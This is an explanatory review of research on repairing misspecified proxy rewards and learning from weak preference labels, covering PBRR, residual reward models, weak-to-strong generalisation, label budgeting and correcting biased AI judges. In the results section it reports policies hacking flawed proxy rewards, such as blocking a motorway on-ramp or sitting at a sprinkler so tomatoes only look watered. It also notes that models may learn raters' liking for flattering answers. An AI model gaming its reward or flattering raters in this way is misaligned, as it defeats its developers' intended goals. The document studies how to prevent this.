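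The third term is based on the assumption that the proxy's rewards are too high. Suppose the proxy gives the preferred trajectory a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 5, while the preferences imply a true gap of 1 in favour of the preferred one. The correction $g$ has to move the gap by 4. The ordinary loss is the same whether $g$ adds 4 to the preferred trajectory's reward, subtracts 4 from the other's, or divides the change between them. With the third term included, subtracting 4 from the other trajectory's reward gives the lowest loss.

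This choice affects what the policy tries next. Raising the winner's reward trains the policy to copy the reference policy, which may be mediocre, while lowering the loser's reward moves it to the option that the proxy scores next highest, which may be much better.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step task that has 100 actions. The proxy ranks action A first and B second, but B is truly the best. The reference policy always takes a third action, C, which is truly better than A. One comparison of A with C pushes A below C, so the policy switches to B and the repair is complete. If pairs were chosen at random, it would take at least 50 comparisons on average just to include A.

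The same logic can leave the policy stuck with B when a fourth action is better than both B and C. If the proxy correctly ranks B above C, the loss discourages further changes. To make this less likely, PBRR weakens the second and third terms as it collects more pairs that the proxy ranks correctly. In the experiments, both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ were 10 divided by the number of such pairs.

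### What the theory guarantees

The main theorem bounds PBRR's regret over $T$ rounds. It assumes that a trajectory's true return is a linear function of $d$ known features, $r(\tau) = \langle\phi(\tau), w^\star\rangle$, with bounded features and weights, and that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. With high probability, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If the developer knows how actions change the environment, the rate in $d$ and $T$ is $d\sqrt{T}$.

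This bound matches, up to constants, an earlier result by Pacchiano and colleagues for a method that learns the reward without a proxy. The bound doesn't depend on how good the proxy is, so it doesn't show that a good proxy reduces the number of labels needed. It applies to a version of PBRR that compares the two most informative policies when the usual pair would provide too little information. The experiments omit this fallback because finding those policies is impractical when the reward is a neural network.

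A second theorem shows that, without the fallback, the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy, given unlimited data and vanishing regularisation. The proof requires noiseless preferences that depend on how far each trajectory falls short of optimal behaviour. Doing at least as well as a weak reference policy is a modest guarantee, so the argument that the method saves labels depends on the experiments.

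### Results on reward-hacking tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used four tasks from Pan and colleagues' 2022 benchmark and simulated preferences from the true reward, with Bradley-Terry noise.

| Task | What the proxy gets wrong | What a policy trained on it does | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic control | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 |
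| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |

These counts overstate the independent evidence. The 6,241 pandemic preferences come from comparing each of 79 trajectories with each of 79 others, so they cover only 158 trajectories.

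There are five baselines. One trains on the unrepaired proxy but keeps the policy close to the reference policy, using a constraint that the researchers chose with access to the true reward. Two learn a reward from scratch, one with such a constraint and one without. The other two learn an additive correction with the ordinary loss, following the robot method of Cao and colleagues, again with and without the constraint.

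After two rounds, PBRR had a higher true return than every baseline on three tasks and tied with learning from scratch on traffic. Two rounds used 722 preferences for traffic and tomatoes, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic task. By the end of training, PBRR matched or beat all the baselines on every task. On a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained directly on the true reward scores 1, it finished above 0 on all four tasks and came close to 1. The results average only three training runs per method.

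Learning from scratch sometimes caught up, but its performance rose and fell as preferences accumulated. After 1,800 preferences on the tomato task, the learned reward was given for entering any square with a tomato, while the true reward is given only for the first visit, so the agent stayed on one tomato. A developer who couldn't check against the true reward wouldn't know at which round to stop.

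The constraint helps when the reference policy is good, but here the reference policies were weak, so staying close to them also limited how much the policy could improve.

### Which parts matter

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the effects of PBRR's loss and its comparisons separately by replacing one at a time. Replacing the loss with the ordinary one made returns lower and less stable on all four tasks. On the tomato task, the correction then gave high reward to the squares the reference policy visited, and the agent stopped exploring the rest. Replacing the comparisons with those of the other methods made PBRR less efficient on every task except traffic.

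Removing just one of the two extra terms hurt performance only on the pandemic and insulin tasks. The term for correctly ranked pairs mattered more on the pandemic task, and the term that protects winners mattered more on the insulin task.

PBRR beat every baseline on the insulin task, which is surprising because the proxy reward there is sometimes too low. It penalises treatments that are good for the patient but expensive, so repairing it should involve raising some rewards. Perhaps the third term helps partly by keeping the correction small, whether the proxy reward is too high or too low.

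A second test used a deliberately over-pessimistic tomato proxy, which gave a negative reward for three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR eventually came close to the best possible return and did better than the other repair methods, but it needed more preferences than with the original proxy. A developer who knows the proxy underrates certain good responses might do better to weaken the third term from the start.

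The reference policy doesn't need to be good. Replacing it with a randomly initialised one barely changed the results, which suggests that it helps mainly by visiting states that the trained policy avoids. Collecting half the preferences on pairs from the trained policy itself slowed early progress on the pandemic and tomato tasks, although the pandemic policy eventually did better that way. On the insulin task, performance fell when a policy trained on the repaired reward for much longer than the policies used during the repair.

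### Correcting a reward without targeted comparisons

At about the same time, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, also added a neural network to a fixed proxy reward, in their case for robots. They trained the network with the ordinary loss on pairs of short clips of the robot's own behaviour. The network receives the proxy reward as an input, so it can learn to rescale or even reverse that reward. Its output stays between −1 and 1, so it can't fix larger errors unless the developer first scales the proxy down.

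The proxy can be a handwritten formula, code from a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations. On simulated manipulation tasks, adding a correction to any of the three beat PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the reward from preferences alone. It also worked better than fine-tuning the proxy. On a button-pressing task where the proxy was learned from demonstrations, fine-tuning it stalled at 20% success, while keeping it fixed and adding a correction reached 100%.

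A proxy also made training less sensitive to wrong labels. When 10% of the preferences were wrong, an agent trained without a proxy pressed the button in 16.0% of attempts, while one trained by the same method with a handwritten proxy pressed it in 98.8%. With 15% wrong, the figures were 2.3% and 46.0%. In another test, five volunteers supplied 400 preferences for a window-opening task, and the agent trained with the corrected proxy again learned faster than the one trained with PEBBLE.

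Cao and colleagues then moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm. On the hardest task, picking up a block and carrying it to a target, the policy trained with a corrected proxy succeeded 95% of the time after 800,000 training steps, while the policy trained with PEBBLE never succeeded. The proxy was only the distance from the hand to the block, so it covered the first part of the task and the preferences had to cover the rest.

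Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that this method did poorly on their tasks. In the tomato grid, the first policy went straight to the sprinkler, so every comparison was between two trips to the sprinkler, and the better trip was the one that passed more tomatoes. The correction therefore raised the reward along that route, and the agent never discovered the tomatoes elsewhere. The researchers suspect that the method succeeds on robots because the proxy rewards in those tasks already move the robot towards its goal.

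This explains the tomato grid convincingly, but the robot experiments include a partial counterexample. When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a handwritten proxy, training on it alone failed, but the corrected version still reached 100% success. The comparison between the methods is also inexact because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original.

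Neither method was tested on language models in these studies, but PBRR's comparisons are easy to adapt to them. The developer trains a model on the proxy reward, draws one response from it and one from the reference model for each prompt, and asks the true raters which they prefer. Transfer Policy Optimization collects the same kind of pair. Retraining a large model after every round would be expensive, so a developer might instead draw $N$ responses from the reference model and take the one with the highest current corrected reward. This best-of-$N$ sampling can find an overrated response only if the reference model produces it among the $N$ samples.

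## Find out what can be learned with no true labels

Adapters, residual correction and reward repair all need at least a few true labels. If a developer has none, enough proxy labels or a capable enough model can sometimes make up for the lack, but only when information from a source other than the labels favours the true preferences.

### The same proxy labels fit opposite preferences

Suppose student doctors prefer painkillers to a blood test for morning headaches. The experienced doctor might agree or might prefer the test, and the students' labels would be the same either way. A procedure that uses only these labels and chooses painkillers with probability $a$ is right with probability $a$ if the doctor agrees and $1-a$ if the doctor doesn't. The smaller of these is at most one half, so no such procedure can guarantee better odds than a coin toss, however many student labels or how much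 computing power it uses.

Bayes' rule identifies what is missing. The proxy labels $D$ depend on the proxy reward $\tilde r$, and for a given $\tilde r$ they are equally probable whatever the true reward $r$ is. Therefore

$$P(r \mid D) = \sum_{\tilde r} P(r \mid \tilde r)\, P(\tilde r \mid D)$$

As labels accumulate, the second factor concentrates on the actual proxy reward. The first factor is the developer's prior belief about how true rewards relate to proxy rewards, and the labels never change it. A developer with good reason to think that student doctors are usually right can learn a lot from their labels, but that reason has to come from outside the labels.

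### Strong models often beat the weak models that label their data

Experiments with language models seem to contradict this argument. In December 2023, researchers at OpenAI reported that large models trained only on a much weaker model's labels usually became more accurate than the weaker model. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

The published version, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describes three steps. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They trained a larger model on those labels alone. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on true labels to see how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

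$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model on true labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the strong model trained on its labels is 66% accurate, and the copy trained on true labels is 80% accurate, the PGR is 30%. A strong model that imitates the supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, has a PGR of zero.

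The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in pretraining compute by a factor of up to ten million. On 22 language datasets, the largest strong models often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, strong models recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

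That last result is the most relevant to preference labels. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models represent the comparison of two chatbot responses less clearly than something like the sentiment of a review. To test this, they first trained the strong model to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without the human ratings. This improved the PGR by roughly 10–20%, even when measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training.

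The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The strong model beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Most attempts to increase the gain failed, including retraining on the strong model's own labels and discarding examples on which a probe disagreed with the supervisor. The most promising attempt used a loss that rewards the strong model for confident predictions. In OpenAI's experiments, this loss had raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between models was widest. It helped on 16 of EleutherAI's 21 datasets, which is weak evidence that it typically helps.

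More recently, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on six preference datasets, with Llama 1B supervising Llama 8B and Qwen 1.7B supervising Qwen 8B. The table shows the strong model's accuracy gain over its supervisor on the same dataset, in percentage points. Anchoring adds a penalty for moving the strong model's activations away from what they were before this training.

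| Dataset | Llama, plain | Llama, anchored | Qwen, plain | Qwen, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 3.57 | −3.06 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.13 | 3.39 | 0.45 | 2.75 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.74 | 2.32 | −0.41 | 0.87 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.09 | 3.39 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.91 | 5.49 | 0.82 | 2.21 |
| RAIL | 1.03 | 1.44 | −0.51 | 0.00 |

With plain training, the Qwen model did worse than its supervisor on three of the six datasets. For Llama, the PGRs ranged from 32% to 146%, far above OpenAI's 10%. This is probably in part because instruction and preference training had already taught the Llama models much of what the labels convey. The gaps were also small, about 2 to 5 points for Llama. PGR becomes meaningless when the gap is tiny, so a developer should look at the accuracies instead. On PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, the Qwen model's gain of 0.82 points corresponds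 to a PGR of about 1,000%.

Le and colleagues emphasise that these gains transfer poorly to other preference datasets, but their results are less discouraging than that suggests. With plain training, the strong model still outperformed its supervisor in 22 of 24 transfers, though sometimes by a fraction of a point. It fell an average of 6.37 points short of the ceiling on the new datasets, but only 1.15 of those points came from using weak labels. The rest remained even with true labels from the original dataset.

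### When a strong model leaves out its supervisor's mistakes

A model trained to copy a weaker one can only improve on it by copying imperfectly, and the imperfections have to fall on the mistakes. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a condition under which this happens. Let $f$ be the true function, $g$ the supervisor's, and $s$ the function closest to $g$ among those the strong model can learn. Writing $\|g-f\|^2$ for the average squared difference between $g$ and $f$, they show that

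$$\|s-f\|^2 \;\le\; \|g-f\|^2 - \|g-s\|^2$$

The strong model's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the last term, the misfit, which measures how badly the strong model reproduces the weak labels.

The proof is short. Expanding the square gives

$$\|g-f\|^2 = \|g-s\|^2 + \|s-f\|^2 + 2\langle g-s,\; s-f\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average product. The theorem assumes that the strong model can learn $f$ and that the functions it can learn form a convex set, so that any mixture of two of them is also learnable. Moving from $s$ a little way towards $f$ therefore stays inside the set and can't get closer to $g$, because $s$ is already the closest function. This means the last term above is at least zero, and dropping it gives the result. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend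 it to cross-entropy, the kind of loss that preference models use.

A developer can measure the misfit without true labels, but using the theorem to calculate the gain from it relies on the assumption that the strong model can learn $f$, which proxy labels can't confirm. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which the assumption fails. The example has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the strong model can use only $u$ and $z$. The supervisor's labels are $2u+z+v$, so the strong model learns $2u+z$. If the truth is $\tfrac12 u+v$, the average squared error rises from 3.25 for the supervisor to 4.25 for the strong model. If the truth is $-\tfrac12 u-v$, it falls from 11.25 to 8.25. The supervisor's labels, the strong model and the misfit are the same in both cases, so a developer couldn't use them to tell whether training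 had raised or lowered the error.

The theorem also guarantees nothing when the misfit is zero. If all of a large language model's parameters are trained, it can probably learn the student doctors' rule for headaches exactly, and it then gives the same advice as the students.

For classification, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes which of a supervisor's mistakes are hard for a strong model to copy. It assumes that the model usually treats similar inputs alike and that wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours. The model then can't reproduce a mistake without also getting some of the neighbours wrong. Suppose the model has to give the same answer to ten similar prompts. If the supervisor is wrong on three of them, fitting the majority makes the model right on all ten, but if the supervisor is wrong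 on eight, the model is wrong on all ten.

Whether inputs are neighbours depends on how the strong model represents them. Lang and colleagues consider a supervisor that labels any text containing "incredible" as positive and any text containing "horrible" as negative. A model whose only input is word counts can fit these labels perfectly by copying the two rules and learn nothing about other texts. A linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model does better than the rules, even on texts that contain neither word.

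A strong model may therefore correct scattered mistakes without help. But the students' mistake about morning headaches covers a whole group of similar patients, so those patients have few correctly labelled neighbours. The same is true of the AI judge that always picks the worse answer about drug interactions.

### What pretraining contributes

In another group of theories, the gain comes from what the strong model learned before it saw any weak labels. Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this. A linear probe trained on true labels was 72% accurate on the activations of the original strong model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels evidently made the right distinction easier to read from the activations, even though many of the labels were wrong.

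*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses how a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, using a simplified reward model. The reward depends on a direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, and pretraining has already narrowed the search to a subspace of $s$ dimensions. The strong model can then find the direction from about $s^{3/2}$ weak labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $s = 100$ that is about 1,000 labels, however large $d$ is. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the strong model's error in the direction is smaller than the supervisor's, so it better explains why few labels suffice than why the strong model outperforms its supervisor.

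Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a strong model can outperform its weak supervisor. In one of their theoretical setups, the strong model learns the easy features of a task from the weak labels and already has the hard ones from pretraining. Without such pretraining, a strong model may never learn the features its supervisor lacks. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves for linear regression that a strong model can filter out the supervisor's noise, but that features missing from the supervisor limit its performance, because fitting the labels makes it discard information it could have learned.

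Pretraining resolves the conflict with the impossibility argument. EleutherAI's researchers compare it to a Bayesian prior. The weak labels fit the supervisor's rule better than they fit the truth, but the strong model starts out much closer to the truth, and limited training on the weak labels doesn't overcome that. In the formula above, pretraining supplies a version of $P(r \mid \tilde r)$.

However, the effect of pretraining doesn't depend on which preferences a developer wants. Suppose two developers train the same pretrained model in the same way on the same crowd labels, but one wants it to follow crowd workers and the other wants it to follow experts. They get the same model. If it departs from the crowd workers' verdicts in the direction of the experts', that helps the second developer and hurts the first.

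The usual experiments avoid this difficulty because the supervisor has learned the strong model's task from true labels. Its mistakes are those of a small model and may look arbitrary to a larger one. Burns and colleagues found that larger strong models copied their supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did. They warn that this may not carry over to human supervisors, since models trained on human text may become very good at predicting human mistakes. A widespread preference for confident or flattering answers is probably easy for a language model to learn. Weak-to-strong generalisation therefore gives more reason for optimism about careless raters than about raters with different values.

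### More weak labels can bring the mistakes back

If the strong model's gain over its weak supervisor comes from copying the weak labels imperfectly, the gain shrinks as the copying improves. Burns and colleagues point out that a strong model fitted to unlimited weak labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly. In their reward-modelling experiments with large gaps between the weak and strong models, accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell before the model had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have improved the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment required true labels.

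Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that the amount of data can have the same effect even when training runs to completion. They study linear regression in which the supervisor and the second model are equally powerful. With few weak labels, the second model has too little information to reproduce the supervisor exactly, and what it loses may be mostly noise. It outperforms the supervisor only with an intermediate number of labels, because with too few it also loses the signal and with too many it copies the noise. That number depends on the noise and on how the inputs vary. If the second model is larger and its number of features is the tighter limit, more weak labels help instead. They cite a study by Busbridge and colleagues, who also found that adding labels from a weaker language model eventually removed the gain.

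A developer therefore can't assume that the largest pool of proxy labels gives the best model. The loss on held-out proxy labels won't reveal the problem, because it keeps improving as the model copies more of the proxy's mistakes. EleutherAI's researchers conclude that someone has to check the result against a more reliable signal than the weak labels. The cheapest check is to have true raters judge pairs on which the trained model and the proxy disagree. If they disagree on 10% of pairs and the true raters side with the model on 60% of those, the model is 2 percentage points more accurate than the proxy.

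### Let the strong model write the training examples

Some methods use weak supervision to indicate the task and rely on the strong model for the answers. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, wanted GPT-3.5 to answer questions in the style of a pirate. The weak model, Falcon 7B, answered in that style but got facts wrong. For example, it named John Wayne when asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on such answers, it picked up the style but became worse at simple tasks, such as finding words that rhyme with "instruct".

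They then put several of Falcon's answers in GPT-3.5's prompt as examples and had it answer the remaining questions again. It now replied in pirate style and correctly named Paul Newman. Fine-tuning on these new answers avoids teaching the model Falcon's mistakes. The theory behind the method assumes that the desired behaviour is a mixture of behaviours the strong model can already produce, and that the weak examples are good enough to identify the mixture. If the examples consistently suggest the wrong behaviour, the strong model will produce better-written versions of that behaviour.

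*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (ICLR 2025) describes a related method for unreliable human supervision. In its experiments, small language models and people working under time limits produced both example answers and comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, still helped somewhat, but DPO on the unreliable comparisons gave no further improvement.

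Iterative label refinement instead uses the comparisons to update the examples for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model writes an alternative to each example answer, and the alternative replaces the original if the comparison favors it. The developer then repeats supervised fine-tuning on the updated examples. This worked better than DPO on several mathematics, coding and safe instruction-following tasks. This may be because a wrong comparison adds at most one bad answer to the examples, while DPO can keep raising the probability of the worse response relative to the better one. The comparisons still have to be right more often than not. If raters consistently preferred worse answers, the method would gradually replace good examples with bad ones.

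### Carry labels over from other tasks

True labels for a different task can also supply the outside information. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on robots that have to follow instructions about how to do something, such as gripping a cup near its top or its base. The demonstrations had preference labels for some tasks but none for a new one.

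Their method first trains one model on the labelled tasks, both to act on a stated preference and to recognise the preference shown in a demonstration. A frozen copy of the recogniser then labels the new demonstrations, and the robot's policy trains on those labels. The simulated experiments covered five kinds of preference, each with eight labelled tasks and one new task with 100 demonstrations. The recogniser labelled the new demonstrations with 96.4% accuracy on average, compared with 51.8% for a general vision-language model without this training and 50% for guessing.

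The resulting policies followed the requested preference 83.8% of the time on average, compared with 59.4% for policies fine-tuned on the new task without labels. (The study's abstract gives 84.8%, but the results for the five kinds of preference average 83.8%.) Both sets of policies completed the task in nearly 90% of attempts. On a real robot, policies followed 37 of 40 requests with the method and 21 of 40 without it. The 37 included some requests in billiards after training on labelled air hockey.

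Further tests on two of the preferences confirmed that the labels mattered. The policies followed requests 83% and 90% of the time with the recogniser's labels, but only 50% and 55% of the time when those labels were shuffled. With true labels for all the new demonstrations, they followed requests 98% and 96% of the time.

The method works because the list of preferences is fixed and each item means the same thing in every task. In most experiments the recogniser only had to choose between two values, such as "low" and "high", and the new demonstrations had to include both. The labels also describe a demonstration without ranking it, since a low grip is correct only when the user asks for one.

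A developer of a language model could try something similar by training a recogniser on expert labels for qualities such as caution or brevity, then applying it to new topics. After training on answers about headaches, it might identify cautious answers about medicines, but it couldn't be used to determine how much caution the experts want in those answers. If the experts judge the new topic by a quality that wasn't in the training labels, this kind of recogniser will still return one of the qualities that was.

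## Decide how many true labels to buy and which pairs to label

Good pretraining or labels from other tasks can make proxy labels more useful, but a developer who wants to know where the proxy raters are wrong has to buy some true labels. The number to buy depends on their price and on how quickly the proxy labels stop helping. Choosing the right pairs to label can matter as much as the number, and some popular selection methods do worse than picking pairs at random.

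### Split a budget between weak and good labels

In an EleutherAI experiment, Mallen and Belrose (2024, *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*) assumed that a correct label costs one dollar and a weak label ten cents. As in EleutherAI's weak-to-strong experiments, Llama 3 8B trained on weak labels from a small model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, but it then also trained on a separate set of correct labels. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as choosing a plausible ending for a story.

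The table gives the best mix found at each budget. The last column is for a variant in which the developer buys correct labels only for the examples where the model's predictions are least certain after the weak stage.

| Budget (dollars) | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy | Accuracy, uncertain examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% | 79% |
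| 1,025 | 30% | 82% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. With a very small budget, the developer can't afford enough labels of either kind to finish training, so they should buy only weak ones. With a medium budget, weak labels train the model most of the way, after which correct labels improve it more per dollar. With a large budget, correct labels alone are enough, and buying weak ones wastes money.

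The shares in the table are based on the number of labels, so they overstate how much of the money goes to weak labels. A developer who spends all 257 dollars at a 90% share buys about 1,220 weak labels and 135 correct ones, and more than half the money goes to the correct ones. At 1,025 dollars and a 30% share, weak labels take only 4% of the money. The budgets also exclude the cost of the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model that produced the weak ones. Leaving out that cost is fair if the proxy raters are student doctors, who are already trained, but not if the developer has to train the weak labeller.

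Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 256 to 1,024 correct examples didn't reliably elicit Llama 3 8B's knowledge but elicited most of Llama 3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Today's models are much stronger, so the exact budgets at which the regimes change are out of date. A cheaper method was to put two weakly labelled examples in the prompt during training, which raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of 65 dollars but helped less or not at all at larger budgets.

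Preferences could shift the balance between weak and true labels either way. Weak labels may stop helping sooner, since Burns and colleagues' strong models usually recovered only a tenth of the performance gap on ChatGPT preferences. But a true preference label is also less useful than a correct answer to a test question, because experts disagree about preferences.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, provide some evidence on preferences. They updated a simple reward model with 32 to 512 human labels from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Adding 256 to 1,024 judge labels on random pairs reduced the resulting policy's regret by an average of 73% compared with using the human labels alone. This looks like the mixed regime, but the method had already learned the judges' typical errors from 8,575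 pairs with both human and judge labels, which were not counted in the budget.

### How many true labels a proxy label can replace

Statisticians have worked out how many proxy labels match a given number of true labels in classification, which for preferences means predicting the response that the true raters would usually choose. This exchange rate depends mostly on pairs near the decision boundary, where the true raters are almost evenly split.

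Cai and Wei (2021), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, assume that the proxy raters lean the same way as the true raters on every case, though perhaps more weakly. If $p$ is the true rate of preferring the first response and $q$ is the proxy rate, the condition is

$$\left|q - \tfrac12\right| \;\ge\; c\,\left|p - \tfrac12\right|^{\gamma}$$

for some constant $c$, with $q$ on the same side of one half as $p$. With $\gamma = 1$, the proxy's lean is at least a fixed fraction of the true one. With $\gamma = 2$ and $c = 1$, the proxy can blur close cases badly. When 90% of true raters prefer a response, perhaps only 66% of proxy raters do, and when 60% of true raters prefer it, perhaps only 51% of proxy raters do.

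Detecting a lean of size $\delta$ takes about $1/\delta^2$ labels. For the pair with a true rate of 60%, that is about 100 true labels or 10,000 proxy labels. The learner can also borrow information from similar prompts, which softens the exchange rate. Cai and Wei prove that, up to constants, $\tilde n$ proxy labels are worth

$$\tilde n^{\,(2s+d)/(2\gamma s + d)}$$

true labels, where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a case and $s$ measures how smoothly the preference rate varies between cases. With $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, 10,000 proxy labels are worth 10,000 true labels if $\gamma = 1$, about 460 if $\gamma = 2$, and 100 if $\gamma = 3$.

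The constants can matter as much as the exponent. Random flips and changes of scale both have $\gamma = 1$, so the formula alone doesn't show the harm they can do. For example, a proxy that divides reward gaps by 5 also divides the lean near a tie by about 5, so it takes about 25 proxy labels to match one true label. If the proxy raters lean the wrong way, as the student doctors do on morning headaches, the condition fails and there is no exchange rate until the developer corrects the labels.

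*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2019) uses a related measure that compares whole prediction rules. Suppose a rule that is 10 percentage points worse than the best one on true labels can be only 1 point worse on proxy labels. Learning from the proxy data then requires detecting a difference a tenth the size, and the number of true labels the proxy data can replace grows only as the square root of the number of proxy labels. The paper also shows that using the better of the two datasets and ignoring the other achieves the best possible rate.

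That can be consistent with the mixed regime, because a best possible rate ignores constant factors, and a gain of several points in accuracy can easily be a constant factor. The theory also assumes that the best rule for the proxy labels is the best rule for the true labels. Weak labels with systematic mistakes break this assumption, and a small number of true labels at the end of training can then correct mistakes that more weak labels can't.

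### Random, uncertain or disputed pairs

Labeling randomly chosen pairs finds errors in proportion to how common they are. If a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs, true labels on 100 random pairs will reveal about 20 errors. The same sample also works for measuring error rates.

A common alternative is to label the pairs on which the current model is least certain. In the EleutherAI experiment, this helped at only one of the budgets in the table. The gain there was 2 points, and results varied by 1 to 2 points between training runs. On Chatbot Arena, Du, Zhang and colleagues found that asking the judges about the most uncertain pairs gave almost three times the regret of asking about random ones.

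A little algebra suggests why. For a reward with a single weight $\theta$ on a feature, a label on a pair whose responses differ by $x$ in that feature carries information

$$p(1-p)\,x^2, \qquad p = \sigma(\theta x)$$

about the weight. Uncertainty makes $p(1-p)$ large, but a pair is often uncertain because the responses are nearly identical, which makes $x^2$ tiny. With $\theta = 1$, a pair with $x = 0.2$ has a 55% favourite and carries information of 0.01. A pair with $x = 2.4$ has a 92% favourite and carries 0.44, which is 44 times as much. The best uncertain pairs are ones whose responses differ a lot in ways that roughly cancel out, such as one that is much more accurate and another that is much kinder.

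Uncertainty is also a poor guide to systematic errors, because raters and models can be confidently wrong. A model trained on the student doctors' labels will predict with high confidence that painkillers are right for a morning headache, and a developer who asks the experienced doctor only about uncertain cases may never discover the mistake.

Disagreement between two proxies is a better signal of error if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges are each independently wrong on 20% of pairs. They disagree on 32% of pairs, and each judge is wrong on half of these. So 100 true labels on disputed pairs reveal about 50 of the first judge's errors, compared with about 20 if the pairs are chosen at random. But if each judge is still wrong on 20% of pairs and a shared bias makes them wrong together on 15%, disputed pairs contain only a quarter of the first judge's errors. Labeling more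 disputed pairs won't expose the shared bias. Comparing student doctors with an AI judge is therefore probably more useful than comparing two AI judges from the same family.

### Choose pairs that separate a judge's bias from real preferences

The main contribution of Du, Zhang and colleagues is a rule for choosing which pairs an AI judge should label when the judge is biased. They assume that humans and the judge choose the first response with probabilities

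$$P_{\text{human}} = \sigma(x^\top\theta), \qquad P_{\text{judge}} = \sigma(x^\top\theta + w^\top a)$$

The vector $x$ holds the differences in features that humans care about, and $w$ holds the differences in features that sway the judge. The developer fits the unknown weights $\theta$ and $a$ together, using judge labels and some human labels.

Suppose $x$ is the difference in accuracy and $w$ the difference in length. In one kind of pair, the more accurate response is also longer, with $x = 4$ and $w = 2$. The developer can learn only the total $4\theta + 2a$ from the judge's labels on these pairs, so they can't tell whether the judge is responding to accuracy or to length. In another kind, the more accurate response is shorter, with $x = 2$ and $w = -4$, and the total is $2\theta - 4a$. The developer needs both kinds of pair to solve for $\theta$ and $a$. If the totals are 3 and −1, then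 $\theta = 0.5$ and $a = 0.5$.

A rule that ignores the bias would buy only the first kind, because accuracy differs more there. Du, Zhang and colleagues instead measure the information about human preferences that remains after estimating the bias:

$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top$$

Here $A$ is the apparent information about $\theta$, $D$ is the information about $a$, and $C$ measures how much the two overlap. Near $\theta = a = 0$, labelling only the first kind of pair gives an apparent 4 units of information per label, but the overlap cancels all of it. A mix of two-thirds the first kind and one-third the second gives 3 apparent units per label, of which about 2.8 are useful. With one human label for every ten judge labels, labelling only the first kind leads to about twelve times as much expected policy loss as the mix.

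The full rule, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, picks the set of pairs that minimises $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(G\, I_{\text{eff}}^{-1})$, where the matrix $G$ gives more weight to errors in $\theta$ that would change the policy's behaviour. The algorithm gives every candidate pair a fractional weight, adjusts the weights to lower this objective, and then rounds them to select the set.

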